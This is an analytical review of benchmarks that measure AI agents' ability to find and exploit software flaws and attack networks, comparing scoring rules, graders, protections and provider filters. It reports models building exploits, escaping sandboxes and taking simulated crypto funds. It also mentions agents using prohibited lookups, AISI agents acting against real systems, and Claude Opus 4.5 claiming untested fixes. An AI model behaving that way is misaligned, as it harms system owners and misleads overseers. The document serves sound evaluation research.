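Tencent discloses more than most about how it got its score. It discarded 127 runs in which the agent had looked up prohibited information online, and reran those tasks. Even if the 127 runs were all successes on different tasks, counting them as failures would leave a score of 75.6%, well above 68.7%. Tencent also withdrew an initial score of 85.1% because the system had received feedback from the grader that the rules didn't allow. After Tencent replaced that feedback with an internal reviewer, the score fell by only 1.1 points.

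Wiz's combined system scored 90.9%. Wiz's *Atlas* describes a system that gives several models different jobs, makes several independent attempts to find each flaw, and keeps the ones that hold up. One run of such a system can include many attempts, so the number of runs is a poor measure of effort.

| | MDASH, May | Atlas | Atuin | AESIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 88.45% | 90.9% | 84.0% | 97% |
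| Models | Several, generally available | Several | GLM-5.1 | Seven |
| Runs per task | Not stated | Not stated | One, plus reruns of invalid runs | Not stated |
| Budget | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About $6,000 and 235 processor-hours in total |
| Feedback from the grader | System submits inputs and collects flags; no more detail | Not stated | Verdict on the fixed program removed after the first score | No access to the fixed program while solving |
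| Knowledge kept between tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Reusable knowledge in general use; not stated for the test | Yes |

The leaderboard scores for these systems aren't directly comparable. CyberGym's creators, Wang and colleagues, list the number of trials beside each score and count a task as solved if any trial succeeds. TrendAI's copy of the August leaderboard shows AESIR first with 97% and MDASH fourth with 91.0%, while Microsoft AI gives 86.3% as its leaderboard score in the same month. The benchmark's single-input rule was introduced in July, so the two companies may be quoting scores under different rules.

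depthfirst is unusual in breaking its result down into steps. On 50 development tasks, depthfirst raised its score from 22% to 30% by replacing Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5. A series of changes to the instructions, tools and division of work then took it to about 51%, and the finished system scored about 53% on some 1,320 other tasks. By this count, the software contributed more than twice as much as the change of model.

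Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so the smaller steps amount to one or two tasks and could be luck. The size of each step also depends on the order in which depthfirst made the changes. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported 50% for its new Opus 4.5, so a single model almost matched the whole system. depthfirst expected its software to raise the new model's score as well, but didn't report testing this.

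### What a second model adds

Combined systems often use several models on the theory that each can solve tasks the others can't. ExploitGym's results seem to support this. Wang and colleagues found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, while Mythos Preview alone solved another 56 and GPT-5.5 alone another 26. The five other models together solved 61 tasks, including only four that neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 had solved.

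| Runs combined | Tasks solved at least once | Maximum running time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 2 hours |
| Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 186 | 4 hours |
| All seven models | 190 | 14 hours |
| All seven, plus six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 239 | 26 hours |

Adding GPT-5.5 to Mythos Preview solved 29 more tasks, but it also meant a second attempt at each task. Each model had only one run per task, so nobody knows how many more tasks a second run of Mythos Preview would have solved.

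By the card method, a second run raises Mythos Preview's number of code-execution successes on ExploitBench by between 23% and 59%. The same increase in ExploitGym would be 36 to 92 tasks, more than GPT-5.5 added. The two benchmarks differ in their targets and protections, so this is only a rough guide, but extra tries could account for the whole gain.

The six-hour runs support the same conclusion. The six other models, with up to 12 hours per task between them, added 33 tasks to Mythos Preview's total. The six-hour runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, also with up to 12 hours per task between them, added 49, mostly from Mythos Preview. Giving the strongest model more time and another try therefore added more tasks than using six different models.

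The Linux kernel tasks provide some evidence of real diversity. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of them and Mythos Preview solved 12, although Mythos Preview was well ahead on the other two kinds of target. At least 10 of GPT-5.5's 29 additional tasks must therefore be kernel tasks. A kernel lead that large would be surprising if GPT-5.5 were simply a weaker version of Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models use different strategies. That may be right, but the models also ran in different tools, and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

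### Giving one model the same effort

A fair test compares the combined system with the best single model, in a harness that suits that model, with the same number of runs and the same spending. If the combined system still scores higher, its design or its mix of models probably explains the difference. Without this comparison, extra runs could plausibly explain the higher score.

The table shows the most that repeated runs could improve the scores of three single models, assuming that each published score comes from a single run and that all tasks are equally hard.

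| Single model | Published score | Upper limit with more runs | Combined system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 68.7% | 90.2% with two | Atuin, 84.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 97.1% with two | MDASH, 88.45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | 98.8% with four | AESIR, 97% |

A few extra runs could in principle close all three gaps, but the real gains would be smaller. Only a test can show how much smaller, and none of the four makers reports one.

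When one run of a system contains many attempts by many agents, a comparison should match spending rather than the number of runs, and the spending should include all the costs of running the system. In the log-searching exercise that Kassianik and colleagues used, paid search services made up a substantial part of the cost of several runs, so counting only tokens would have understated their cost. AESIR's reported $6,000 comes to about $4 per task, and an equal-spending test would give Opus 4.6 that amount plus the cost of AESIR's processor time.

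The single model and the combined system should also have their answers chosen in the same way. If the grader picks the one success from a single model's five runs, it should do the same for the combined system. MDASH scored about four points lower when it had to choose one input itself, although Microsoft AI also excluded some doubtful crashes from that lower score.

*CT0* (2026), a paper on models built for security work, argues that published best-of-several scores shouldn't be compared directly with single-run scores at a fixed budget, because the difference may come entirely from the extra computing. The paper fixes the budget for its own agent tests in advance and reports single attempts. This makes its scores easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show what a rival model could do with equal effort.

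*CyberEvolver* (2026) comes closer to the full control. It compares an agent that revises itself between attempts with ordinary agents that get four attempts per task. It also reports the tokens used by both sides, counting all 16 of its own agent's passes at each challenge. For the ordinary agents, it estimates the total by multiplying the tokens used per attempt by four. Readers can check whether the higher-scoring agent also used more tokens, though tokens are only part of the cost.

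The most direct challenge to combined systems is still Dhakal and colleagues' comparison with repeated runs of plain coding agents. But it covers only web hacking, and a specialised system might have a larger advantage on browser engines or kernels. Judging by AESIR's figure of $4 per task, one pass through CyberGym would cost about $6,000, so a similar test there would be fairly cheap.

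## What counts as success: crash, primitive, code execution or flag

Two evaluators can give a model the same harness, budget and number of runs and still publish very different scores if they count success at different points in an attack. The same Claude Opus 4.7 runs on ExploitBench's 41 V8 flaws score 24 if success means triggering the flaw, 12 if it means building a primitive inside the engine, and zero if it means executing code.

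### Six finishing lines

The table lists the main finishing lines in rough order of consequence.

| Finishing line | What happens | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | The program executes the lines that contain the mistake | The agent found the right place | That the agent can set off the flaw |
| Crash | An input makes the program stop or report a memory error | The flaw is real | That an attacker could gain anything beyond an interruption |
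| Primitive | The agent gains a partial, controllable power, such as reading memory that should be out of reach | The agent can steer the flaw's effects | That this power is enough to take over the program |
| Code execution | The target runs instructions the agent chose | The agent controls the program under test | That the exploit would work on other versions or escape notice |
| Captured flag | The agent retrieves a secret string | The agent got past whatever protected the string | Which flaw it used |
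| Completed chain | The agent works through several machines to a final goal | The agent can combine many steps | That any single step was hard, or that active defenders would have failed to stop it |

The order reflects how much harm each result could do, not how hard it is to achieve. Lee and Brumley point out that attacks on networks depend on how the machines are configured and on moving between them, and don't involve building memory primitives. An agent could therefore complete a chain like The Last Ones and still fail on every flaw in ExploitBench.

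The meaning of a flag depends on where the benchmark's builders put it. In a capture-the-flag competition, an agent may be able to get the flag by exploiting one deliberate mistake in a small program. In ExploitGym, an agent can read the flag only by running code with privileges it should not have, so capturing the flag also proves code execution.

Some serious flaws rarely cause a crash. Lee and Brumley found this in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. The flaws make the compiler produce wrong instructions, which the usual crash detectors miss. Wang and colleagues describe an ExploitGym task whose starting input only set off an internal check in a debugging version of V8. In the ordinary version, the input produced only a harmless error. GPT-5.4 still turned the underlying flaw into code execution, with V8's protections off.

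Other flaws don't fit this sequence. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. One let a user delete another customer's project because the software never checked who was asking. An attacker could do damage this way without a crash, a primitive or code execution.

Exploits that achieve code execution also differ in reliability, which a simple count of successes may not show. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one V8 flaw, Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits depended on chance.

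### How graders check

CyberGym counts an input as a success if it crashes the unrepaired version of a program but not the repaired one. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues also credited crashes in the repaired version, which mean that the agent found another flaw or that the repair was incomplete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the intended flaws and crashed the repaired version on 2.2% of tasks.

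CyberGym's crashes come from programs with built-in error detectors, which stop the program at the first illegal use of memory, even if a copy without them might keep running. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the programs without these detectors, because an attacker can't exploit a program that shuts down at the first error.

ExploitBench's grader checks 16 capabilities in five tiers, which Lee and Brumley number from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

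| Tier | Capabilities | How the grader checks them | Highest average score without going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Reaching the code | 2 | Records which lines the program executed | 12.5% |
| 4. Triggering the flaw | 3 | Looks for memory errors and compares the faulty and fixed versions | 31% |
| 3. Primitives inside the engine | 4 | Sets random challenges that require a working primitive | 56% |
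| 2. Primitives outside V8's sandbox | 5 | Sets similar challenges beyond the sandbox | 88% |
| 1. Control of the program | 2 | Checks for a jump to a random location and for a random action | 100% |

The random challenges matter because agents often submit answers that would work only once. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions in their main test that contained a fixed memory address, either leaked or guessed. The grader changes the addresses each time it runs a submission, so none of these submissions earned credit.

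*KEX-bench* applies a similar method to kernels, the core programs of operating systems. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, built its 45 tasks from 40 known flaws in Linux and Windows. Each task names one of five primitives:

- leaking a secret kernel address
- controlling which instruction runs next
- reading a monitored block of memory
- overwriting a monitored block of memory
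- writing a chosen value to a chosen address

The grader sets fresh random targets and inspects the kernel from outside the agent's program. A crash alone earns nothing.

ExploitGym has a two-part test. The agent must submit the flag, and then a model reads the record of the run and judges whether the agent used the intended flaw.

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both measure code execution on V8 but define it differently. ExploitGym accepts any route that ends with the target launching a privileged program that reads the flag. ExploitBench requires the agent's own instructions to carry out a random action in V8's main thread (the part that runs a page's JavaScript). Lee and Brumley prefer this stricter test because it excludes shortcuts such as using debugging-only features. They acknowledge that it also rejects some genuine exploits and that ExploitGym's test is better for counting the flaws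 that allow any code execution.

### How the finishing line changes the results

The table shows how many of ExploitBench's 41 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Primitive inside the engine | Primitive outside the sandbox | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
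| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models score about the same on reaching the faulty code, because the agent receives the patch, which shows where the mistake is. Some patches include a test that triggers the flaw. Second place goes to GPT-5.5 for triggering flaws, but to Gemini 3.1 Pro for building primitives inside the engine.

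Mythos Preview built primitives inside the engine on 14 flaws but got no further, and more of its attempts ended at the sandbox than at any other stage. Lee and Brumley write that it shows no barrier within the ladder, but their claim covers only the 21 flaws where it got past the sandbox.

KEX-bench shows a similar gap between crashes and primitives. These results come from one run per task, without an example input that triggers the flaw.

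| Model | Linux crashes (of 25) | Linux primitives (of 25) | Windows crashes (of 20) | Windows primitives (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

On Linux, Sonnet 4.6 caused fewer crashes than GPT-5.4 but built more primitives. They differ by only two tasks on each measure, so this could be chance. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is more convincing. Opus 4.6 built the required primitive on two thirds of the tasks where it caused a crash, while GPT-5.4 did so on less than a third. A benchmark that counted only crashes would make these two models look much closer than they are.

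### Whether an unintended route should count

In ExploitGym, agents often captured the flag through a flaw other than the one the task intended. Wang and colleagues report both how many flags agents captured and how many of those captures used the intended flaw.

| Model | Flags captured | Counted successes | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
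| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 tasks on counted successes but by only 16 on flags. GLM-5.1 captured more flags than Opus 4.7 but had fewer counted successes.

When Wang and colleagues read the records, they found that agents that abandoned the intended flaw usually did so after noticing a more useful one nearby. Less often, an agent decided that the intended flaw was unexploitable and searched for a new one. In a few cases, it tested the program with large numbers of random inputs.

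Wang and colleagues give two reasons for not counting these routes. First, real software has many flaws, some much easier to exploit than the intended one, and a model may already know about flaws in old versions. Second, a score tied to one flaw allows a fair comparison between agents. It also helps defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is.

The case against this rule is that an attacker who wants a file doesn't care which mistake exposes it. The rule can also penalize good judgement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of ExploitGym's flaws may be impossible to exploit, so an agent may be right to abandon one and find another. They also call the unintended successes an important sign of capability in their own right.

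Flags can overstate the danger to current software, though, because the targets are old versions and developers may have long since fixed the flaw the agent used. The flag count is more useful for judging what an agent could do to an unpatched machine, while a security team deciding which flaw to fix first would learn more from the count of intended successes.

When the instructions don't specify a flaw, the score also depends on which flaws count. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, gave agents a program's source code without describing any flaw. The agent had to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it without breaking the program. Shi and colleagues count the repair of any flaw as a success, but they also report how often the agent repaired the flaw on their list. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22 points on the first measure (65.9% to 43.8%) but by less than 2 points on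 the second (22.2% to 20.5%).

These agents did not know which flaw to look for, so finding the listed one was partly luck, and the broader measure is fairer here. In ExploitGym the agent knows which flaw to use, so there is a better case for counting only exploits of that flaw.

An automated grader can miss a success that the benchmark's designers didn't intend. In BountyBench's discovery tasks, an exploit normally counts only if it stops working once one of the known flaws is repaired. A new flaw has no repaired version to test against yet. The grader also checks for visible damage, such as deleted data or a server that stops responding, but an agent that found a new flaw without such effects could score nothing.

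### Why partial credit isn't a success rate

The ExploitBench leaderboard averages partial credit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the score as the average fraction of capabilities an agent demonstrates across runs. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley's leaderboard listed Mythos Preview at 9.90 out of 16 with automatic reminders and 9.55 without them.

The second figure is equivalent to 60%. But without reminders, Mythos Preview achieved code execution in 24% to 36% of single runs. Reading the 60% as the rate of working exploits would overestimate it about twofold.

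The last column of the tier table shows how this happens. A model that demonstrated everything in the bottom three tiers on every flaw would average 56% without leaving V8's sandbox, and one that demonstrated everything except code execution would average 94%. The average can also be too low, because Lee and Brumley's harness ends a run as soon as the model achieves code execution. A model that achieved it every time could therefore miss credit for some of the other capabilities.

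LLM Stats, a website that tracks benchmark scores, wrongly describes the ExploitBench score as the fraction of challenges where the model "captures the target". It lists Claude Fable 5 at 0.780. If that figure is the leaderboard's average, the model demonstrated an average of about 12.5 of the 16 capabilities per flaw. It could have reached that average whether it executed code on every flaw or on none.

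Partial credit is still useful for comparing models that never reach the final tier. Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 both scored zero on code execution, but Opus 4.7 built primitives from 12 flaws and Haiku 4.5 from none. Lee and Brumley also suggest that defenders could use the tiers to decide which flaws to fix first, since a flaw that an agent can use to escape the sandbox is more urgent than one that only causes a crash. A separate count for each tier gives readers this information without an average that they could mistake for a success rate.

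### Programs and models as graders

Lee and Brumley use only programs to grade ExploitBench submissions. The result depends on the submission and the grader's random settings, so anyone can reproduce it, whereas a model acting as judge may give different grades to the same evidence. Consistency matters even more when developers use a benchmark for training, because inconsistent grades make it harder for the model to learn what worked.

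A grader also shouldn't rely on the agent's account of its own work. Shi and colleagues examined 200 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it sometimes claimed to have fixed a flaw when it hadn't tested the fix. In other runs it emphasised the steps that had worked and played down the tests that had failed.

Jang and colleagues tested KEX-bench's Linux graders on 108 cases, including correct answers, wrong answers and attempts to fool the graders. The graders gave the expected result in all 324 runs of these cases. They didn't test the Windows grader in the same way.

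A program can easily check a flag, but it is much harder to write one that identifies which flaw the agent used. ExploitGym therefore uses a program to check the flag and two model judges, GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, to identify the flaw.

Wang and colleagues validated the judges on 59 runs that had captured the flag. Two of the researchers independently decided whether each run had used the intended flaw, and one run was dropped because neither was sure. Of the remaining 58, the two researchers judged that 30 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58. The Claude judge agreed on 56, wrongly accepting two exploits that used a different flaw.

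This is good evidence that the judges are usually right, but 28 unintended exploits are too few to rule out occasional mistakes. A judge that wrongly accepts one in ten such exploits on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 28 right.

As a further safeguard for most models' results, both judges assessed all 313 flag captures from the five models that Anthropic didn't test itself. They agreed on 294, and people decided the other 19.

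Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge assessed those runs. The benchmark's highest score therefore depends on one judge, made by the same company as the model it was judging. If that judge wrongly accepts unintended exploits at the rate found in the validation test (2 in 28), about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes shouldn't count. The true error rate could plausibly be as high as 24%, in which case about 21 shouldn't count. Mythos Preview would still have about 136 successes, more than GPT-5.5's 120, so the judge's errors probably don't explain its lead.

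### Success measured in money

Counting flaws gives a trivial one the same weight as a disastrous one. BountyBench also reports success in dollars. An agent that finds a flaw earns the reward the company paid for the original report, and an agent that repairs one earns the reward for the fix. Three of the eight agents each found 2 of the 40 flaws, a score of 5%, but they earned $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400.

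One expensive flaw could have decided the ranking. The best agent found five flaws worth $3,720 in total, while the largest reward for a single report was $30,485. No agent can have found that flaw, because the distinct flaws the agents found were worth only $5,825 in total. An agent that found only that flaw would have scored 2.5% and earned about eight times as much as the winner.

Totals across agents can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents completed repairs worth $69,508, but this total counts a repair once for each agent that made it. Counting each repair only once gives $14,794. The rewards also show only what companies paid for help. An attack could cost them far more, and Zhang and colleagues did not price the exploits themselves.

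Xiao, Killian and colleagues measure the monetary value of attacks more directly. In their benchmark, *SCONE-bench*, an agent attacks copies of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, on a simulated blockchain. Its score is the value of what it steals. Xiao and colleagues prefer this to a success rate because attackers care about money, not the number of flaws they exploit. A success rate also doesn't measure how well an agent exploits a flaw. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both exploited the same flaw in a contract called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 applied the flaw more widely and took $3.5 million.

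FPC also shows a weakness of the measure, which is that one or two contracts can make up most of the total. To reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training, Xiao and colleagues separately examined contracts that attackers exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The agents exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million in total, and two contracts accounted for 92% of the value. FPC alone made up about 95% of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million.

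Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few contracts dominate the totals. They also found that an exploit's value depended mainly on how much money the contract held and almost not at all on how complex the contract was, so a model can earn a huge score by solving one easy task.

The choice of measure also affects how fast progress seems to be. Over a year, the share of these contracts that agents could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, or 28-fold. The value of the exploits rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, or 920-fold. Without the two largest contracts, the final value would have been about $370,000.

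Cheng and colleagues later tested Anthropic's models on 12 newer contracts. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12. Another model could have exploited 11. A reader can't tell from the dollar total alone whether a model is better at exploiting contracts in general or solved one very valuable task that the others missed.

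These totals are also revenue, not profit. Every contract in the benchmark has a known flaw, but a real attacker would have to pay to search many contracts that have none. Xiao and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It found two it could exploit, for a total of $3,694, and the search cost $3,476.

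## Which protections were on and what the agent was told

Evaluators who define success the same way can still set up the attack differently. They can turn the target's protections on or off, tell the agent more or less about the flaw, include or leave out defenders, and keep or remove the model provider's safeguards. Each choice changes what a reader can learn from the score.

| Condition | Question the score helps to answer |
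|---|---|
| Protections off | Can the model turn this flaw into an attack at all? |
| Protections on | Can it attack the program roughly as people use it? |
| Crashing input supplied | Given proof of a flaw, can it build an exploit? |
| Repair supplied | Can it attack people who haven't installed the update? |
| Only a goal supplied | Can it find its own way in? |
| No defenders | Can it carry out the steps if nobody interferes? |
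| Safeguards removed | What is the model able to do? |
| Safeguards on | What can an ordinary customer get the provider's service to do? |

### What the common protections are for

Many of these benchmarks use memory flaws, which let an attacker read or change parts of a program's memory that should be out of reach. Several standard protections make such flaws harder to exploit.

| Protection | Purpose |
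|---|---|
| Address randomisation | Loads code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is |
| Stack canary | Puts a secret value beside important data, so the program can detect an overwrite and stop |
| V8's heap sandbox | Confines the damage from a corrupted JavaScript object to one region of memory |
| Browser process sandbox | Runs a web page's code with very few rights, so control of that code isn't control of the computer |
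| System sandbox | Limits what a program can ask of the operating system |

ExploitGym has two security settings that can be switched on or off for each kind of target. For ordinary programs, they are address randomisation and stack canaries. For V8, they are address randomisation and the heap sandbox. For the Linux kernel, one setting controls address randomisation and the other controls whether unprivileged programs can reach some additional parts of the kernel.

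### ExploitGym with protections off and on

Wang and colleagues ran the main test, which had a two-hour limit, with these protections off. They then turned the protections on and re-ran the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
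| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

When protections were turned on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. As a result, Mythos Preview went from solving about 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 to solving more than twice as many. Most of the change came from V8. GPT-5.5 stayed ahead on the Linux kernel.

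The last row shows one advantage of testing with protections off, which is that the models can be ranked by ability. With protections on, all four models would probably have scored at or near zero.

The experiment can't show that the protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits. Each model had only one run at each task in the main test, and some of the successes were lucky, so a model that retried its solved tasks with nothing changed would fail some of them. To separate bad luck from the effect of the protections, Wang and colleagues would need to re-run the solved tasks with the protections still off, and they don't report such a control.

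ExploitBench gives a rough idea of how much chance affects these results. Lee and Brumley's three runs per flaw imply that a second run of Mythos Preview under identical conditions would repeat between 41% and 77% of its code-execution successes. If ExploitGym were similar, a control run would solve between 65 and 121 of the 157 tasks. The protections would then account for the fall from that number to 45, a loss of between 31% and 63%. The two benchmarks use different flaws and limits, so the true figure could lie outside this range. Chance is a much less likely explanation for GPT-5.4's fall from 54 to 3.

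The design also misses some successes. Nobody re-ran the 741 tasks that Mythos Preview failed in the main test, and it might have solved some of them on a second try, even with protections on. Its real score with protections on is therefore probably higher than 45 out of 898, or 5%.

The comparison also doesn't show which protection caused the difference, because Wang and colleagues switched on all of a target's protections together. They do follow one of GPT-5.4's V8 exploits in detail, and in that case address randomisation and the sandboxes blocked different parts of the attack.

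### An engine on its own and a whole browser

Lee and Brumley kept V8's sandbox and its other standard protections on throughout ExploitBench. They argue that switching off protections that real users have changes which ability a benchmark measures. This is a good argument for anyone who wants to know about attacks on current browsers. Anthropic's test of exploits for Firefox ran without some of the browser's protections, so a success there is weaker evidence that the same exploit would work on a real user's computer.

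In both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, agents attack d8, a small program that runs V8 by itself, rather than a whole browser. Chrome also runs V8 inside a process sandbox, so an attacker who gains code execution in V8 must still escape that sandbox to take over the computer. ExploitBench agents can also practise on a copy of the exact version they are attacking.

SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests on hardened software, GPT-6 Astra escaped a browser's sandbox to run commands on the underlying machine, and combined several flaws to gain full administrative control of an operating system. These results go further than ExploitGym's with protections on, which date from May 2026 and so are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

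A test on a real product can still leave out part of an attack. Irregular says one of Astra's findings would need an additional sandbox escape to become a complete attack. Astra also found a flaw in an up-to-date phone that lets an app change or delete text messages when it only has permission to read them. To exploit it, an attacker would first have to get such an app onto the phone and obtain that permission. A score on a fully protected system therefore also depends on how much access the agent has at the start.

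### What the agent knows at the start

Each piece of information saves the agent some work. With the source code, it doesn't have to work out what the program does from the compiled version. A description of the flaw narrows the search, and a crashing input shows how to trigger the flaw. The patch usually shows which lines were wrong, but the agent may still have to find a way to reach them.

ExploitGym can give the agent the repair as well as a crashing input, but Wang and colleagues withheld the repair by default to make the task more realistic. ExploitBench gives the agent the repair but no separate crashing input.

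While they work, ExploitBench's agents can also compare how five builds of the faulty program and four of the repaired one behave, and they get the grader's verdict on each submission. An ExploitGym agent can attack its target repeatedly and reset it, but it has no grader to confirm partial progress.

These tests are difficult to rank from easy to hard because a test can make the task harder with stronger protections and easier with more information. ExploitBench, for example, has harder protections than ExploitGym's main test but gives the agent the repair. The two benchmarks' V8 results show this problem.

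| | ExploitGym, V8 tasks | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 185 | 41 |
| Protections | Off | On |
| Crashing input | Supplied | Not supplied separately |
| Repair | Withheld | Supplied |
| Mythos Preview, code execution in one run | 21% | 24% to 36% |
| GPT-5.5, code execution in one run | 15% | 0% |

Mythos Preview did better on ExploitBench, where protections were on, than on ExploitGym, while GPT-5.5 did much worse on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym. The benchmarks also differ in the flaws they test, their harnesses and their limits, so these figures can't show how much any one condition matters.

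The same help may also benefit one model more than another. Knowing exactly where the mistake is could save a lot of time for a model that can get past V8's sandbox, but it won't produce code execution for a model that always gets stuck there. To measure this, an evaluator would have to run the same models on the same flaws with protections on and off, each with and without the repair. Neither paper reports such a test.

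Agents with internet access can also look up information. Wang and colleagues blocked almost everything except the downloads needed to install software and build V8, partly to stop agents from searching for answers. AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened its rules after agents in a small number of runs used their access to act against real systems. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had improved its controls. Its scores from before and after the change may not be fully comparable on tasks where looking things up helps.

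### Networks with nobody defending them

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. After Claude Mythos Preview completed it in April 2026, the AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute said it couldn't be sure the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

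AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did better, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure was little evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that even after these results, AISI said its evidence didn't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

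The lack of a penalty for noise probably matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra's scores on Irregular's network-attack and evasion challenges suggest that a model can be excellent at breaking in but much less reliable at avoiding detection. But the two sets contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder an attack becomes when the model has to stay hidden.

Antivirus software may have contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to complete AISI's Doing Life range, but that network also differs from The Last Ones in its layout and in the steps it requires. AISI would have to run Doing Life with the antivirus software switched off to measure its effect.

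Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The range described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate Windows networks for its offices, system management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and was told only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research network.

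This is a much better test of independent attack than a range with a planned route, but it still differs from an attack on a real company. The security software ran automatically, and no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, so a real security team would have had many hours to notice and react.

Two other conditions helped the models. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well inside the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, protects stored login secrets, and its absence could have mattered because the agent had to prove its success by recovering a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer machines first.

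Some of the differences may have made Zero Energy harder than a typical company network. It was small and tidy, with no old, forgotten systems to attack and no employees to trick. It also had none of the cloud services that most companies now use, which could help or hinder an attacker. There is no simple way to convert the models' perfect record on Zero Energy into a success rate against real companies.

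### When a low score reflects safeguards

A model may score badly because it can't do the task or because something stops it from trying. OpenAI and Anthropic switch off their filters for approved security research, and they did so for ExploitGym's main test. The models can still refuse because of their training.

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on. The filters blocked 88.2% of runs before the agent used any tools. In the remaining runs, the agent made an average of 4.4 successful requests to the model and got no further than examining the target. The same model had solved 120 tasks with the filters off, so someone who saw only the filtered result could badly underestimate its ability. But the researchers used ordinary instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the filters would stop someone trying to get around them.

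Refusals by the models themselves had much less effect on ExploitGym. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times. If GPT-5.4 had solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, it would have gained about two successes. Even if it had solved all 36, it would have had 90 successes, well behind GPT-5.5. On Cybench, however, refusals could determine the result, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol in Kassianik and colleagues' first test.

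An agent can give up on a task without refusing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 often ended their ExploitGym runs early after judging a flaw unexploitable. Some of those decisions may have been right, and others may have reflected poor judgement or a lack of persistence. A refusal, an early exit and two hours of failed work all score zero, so a report should count them separately.

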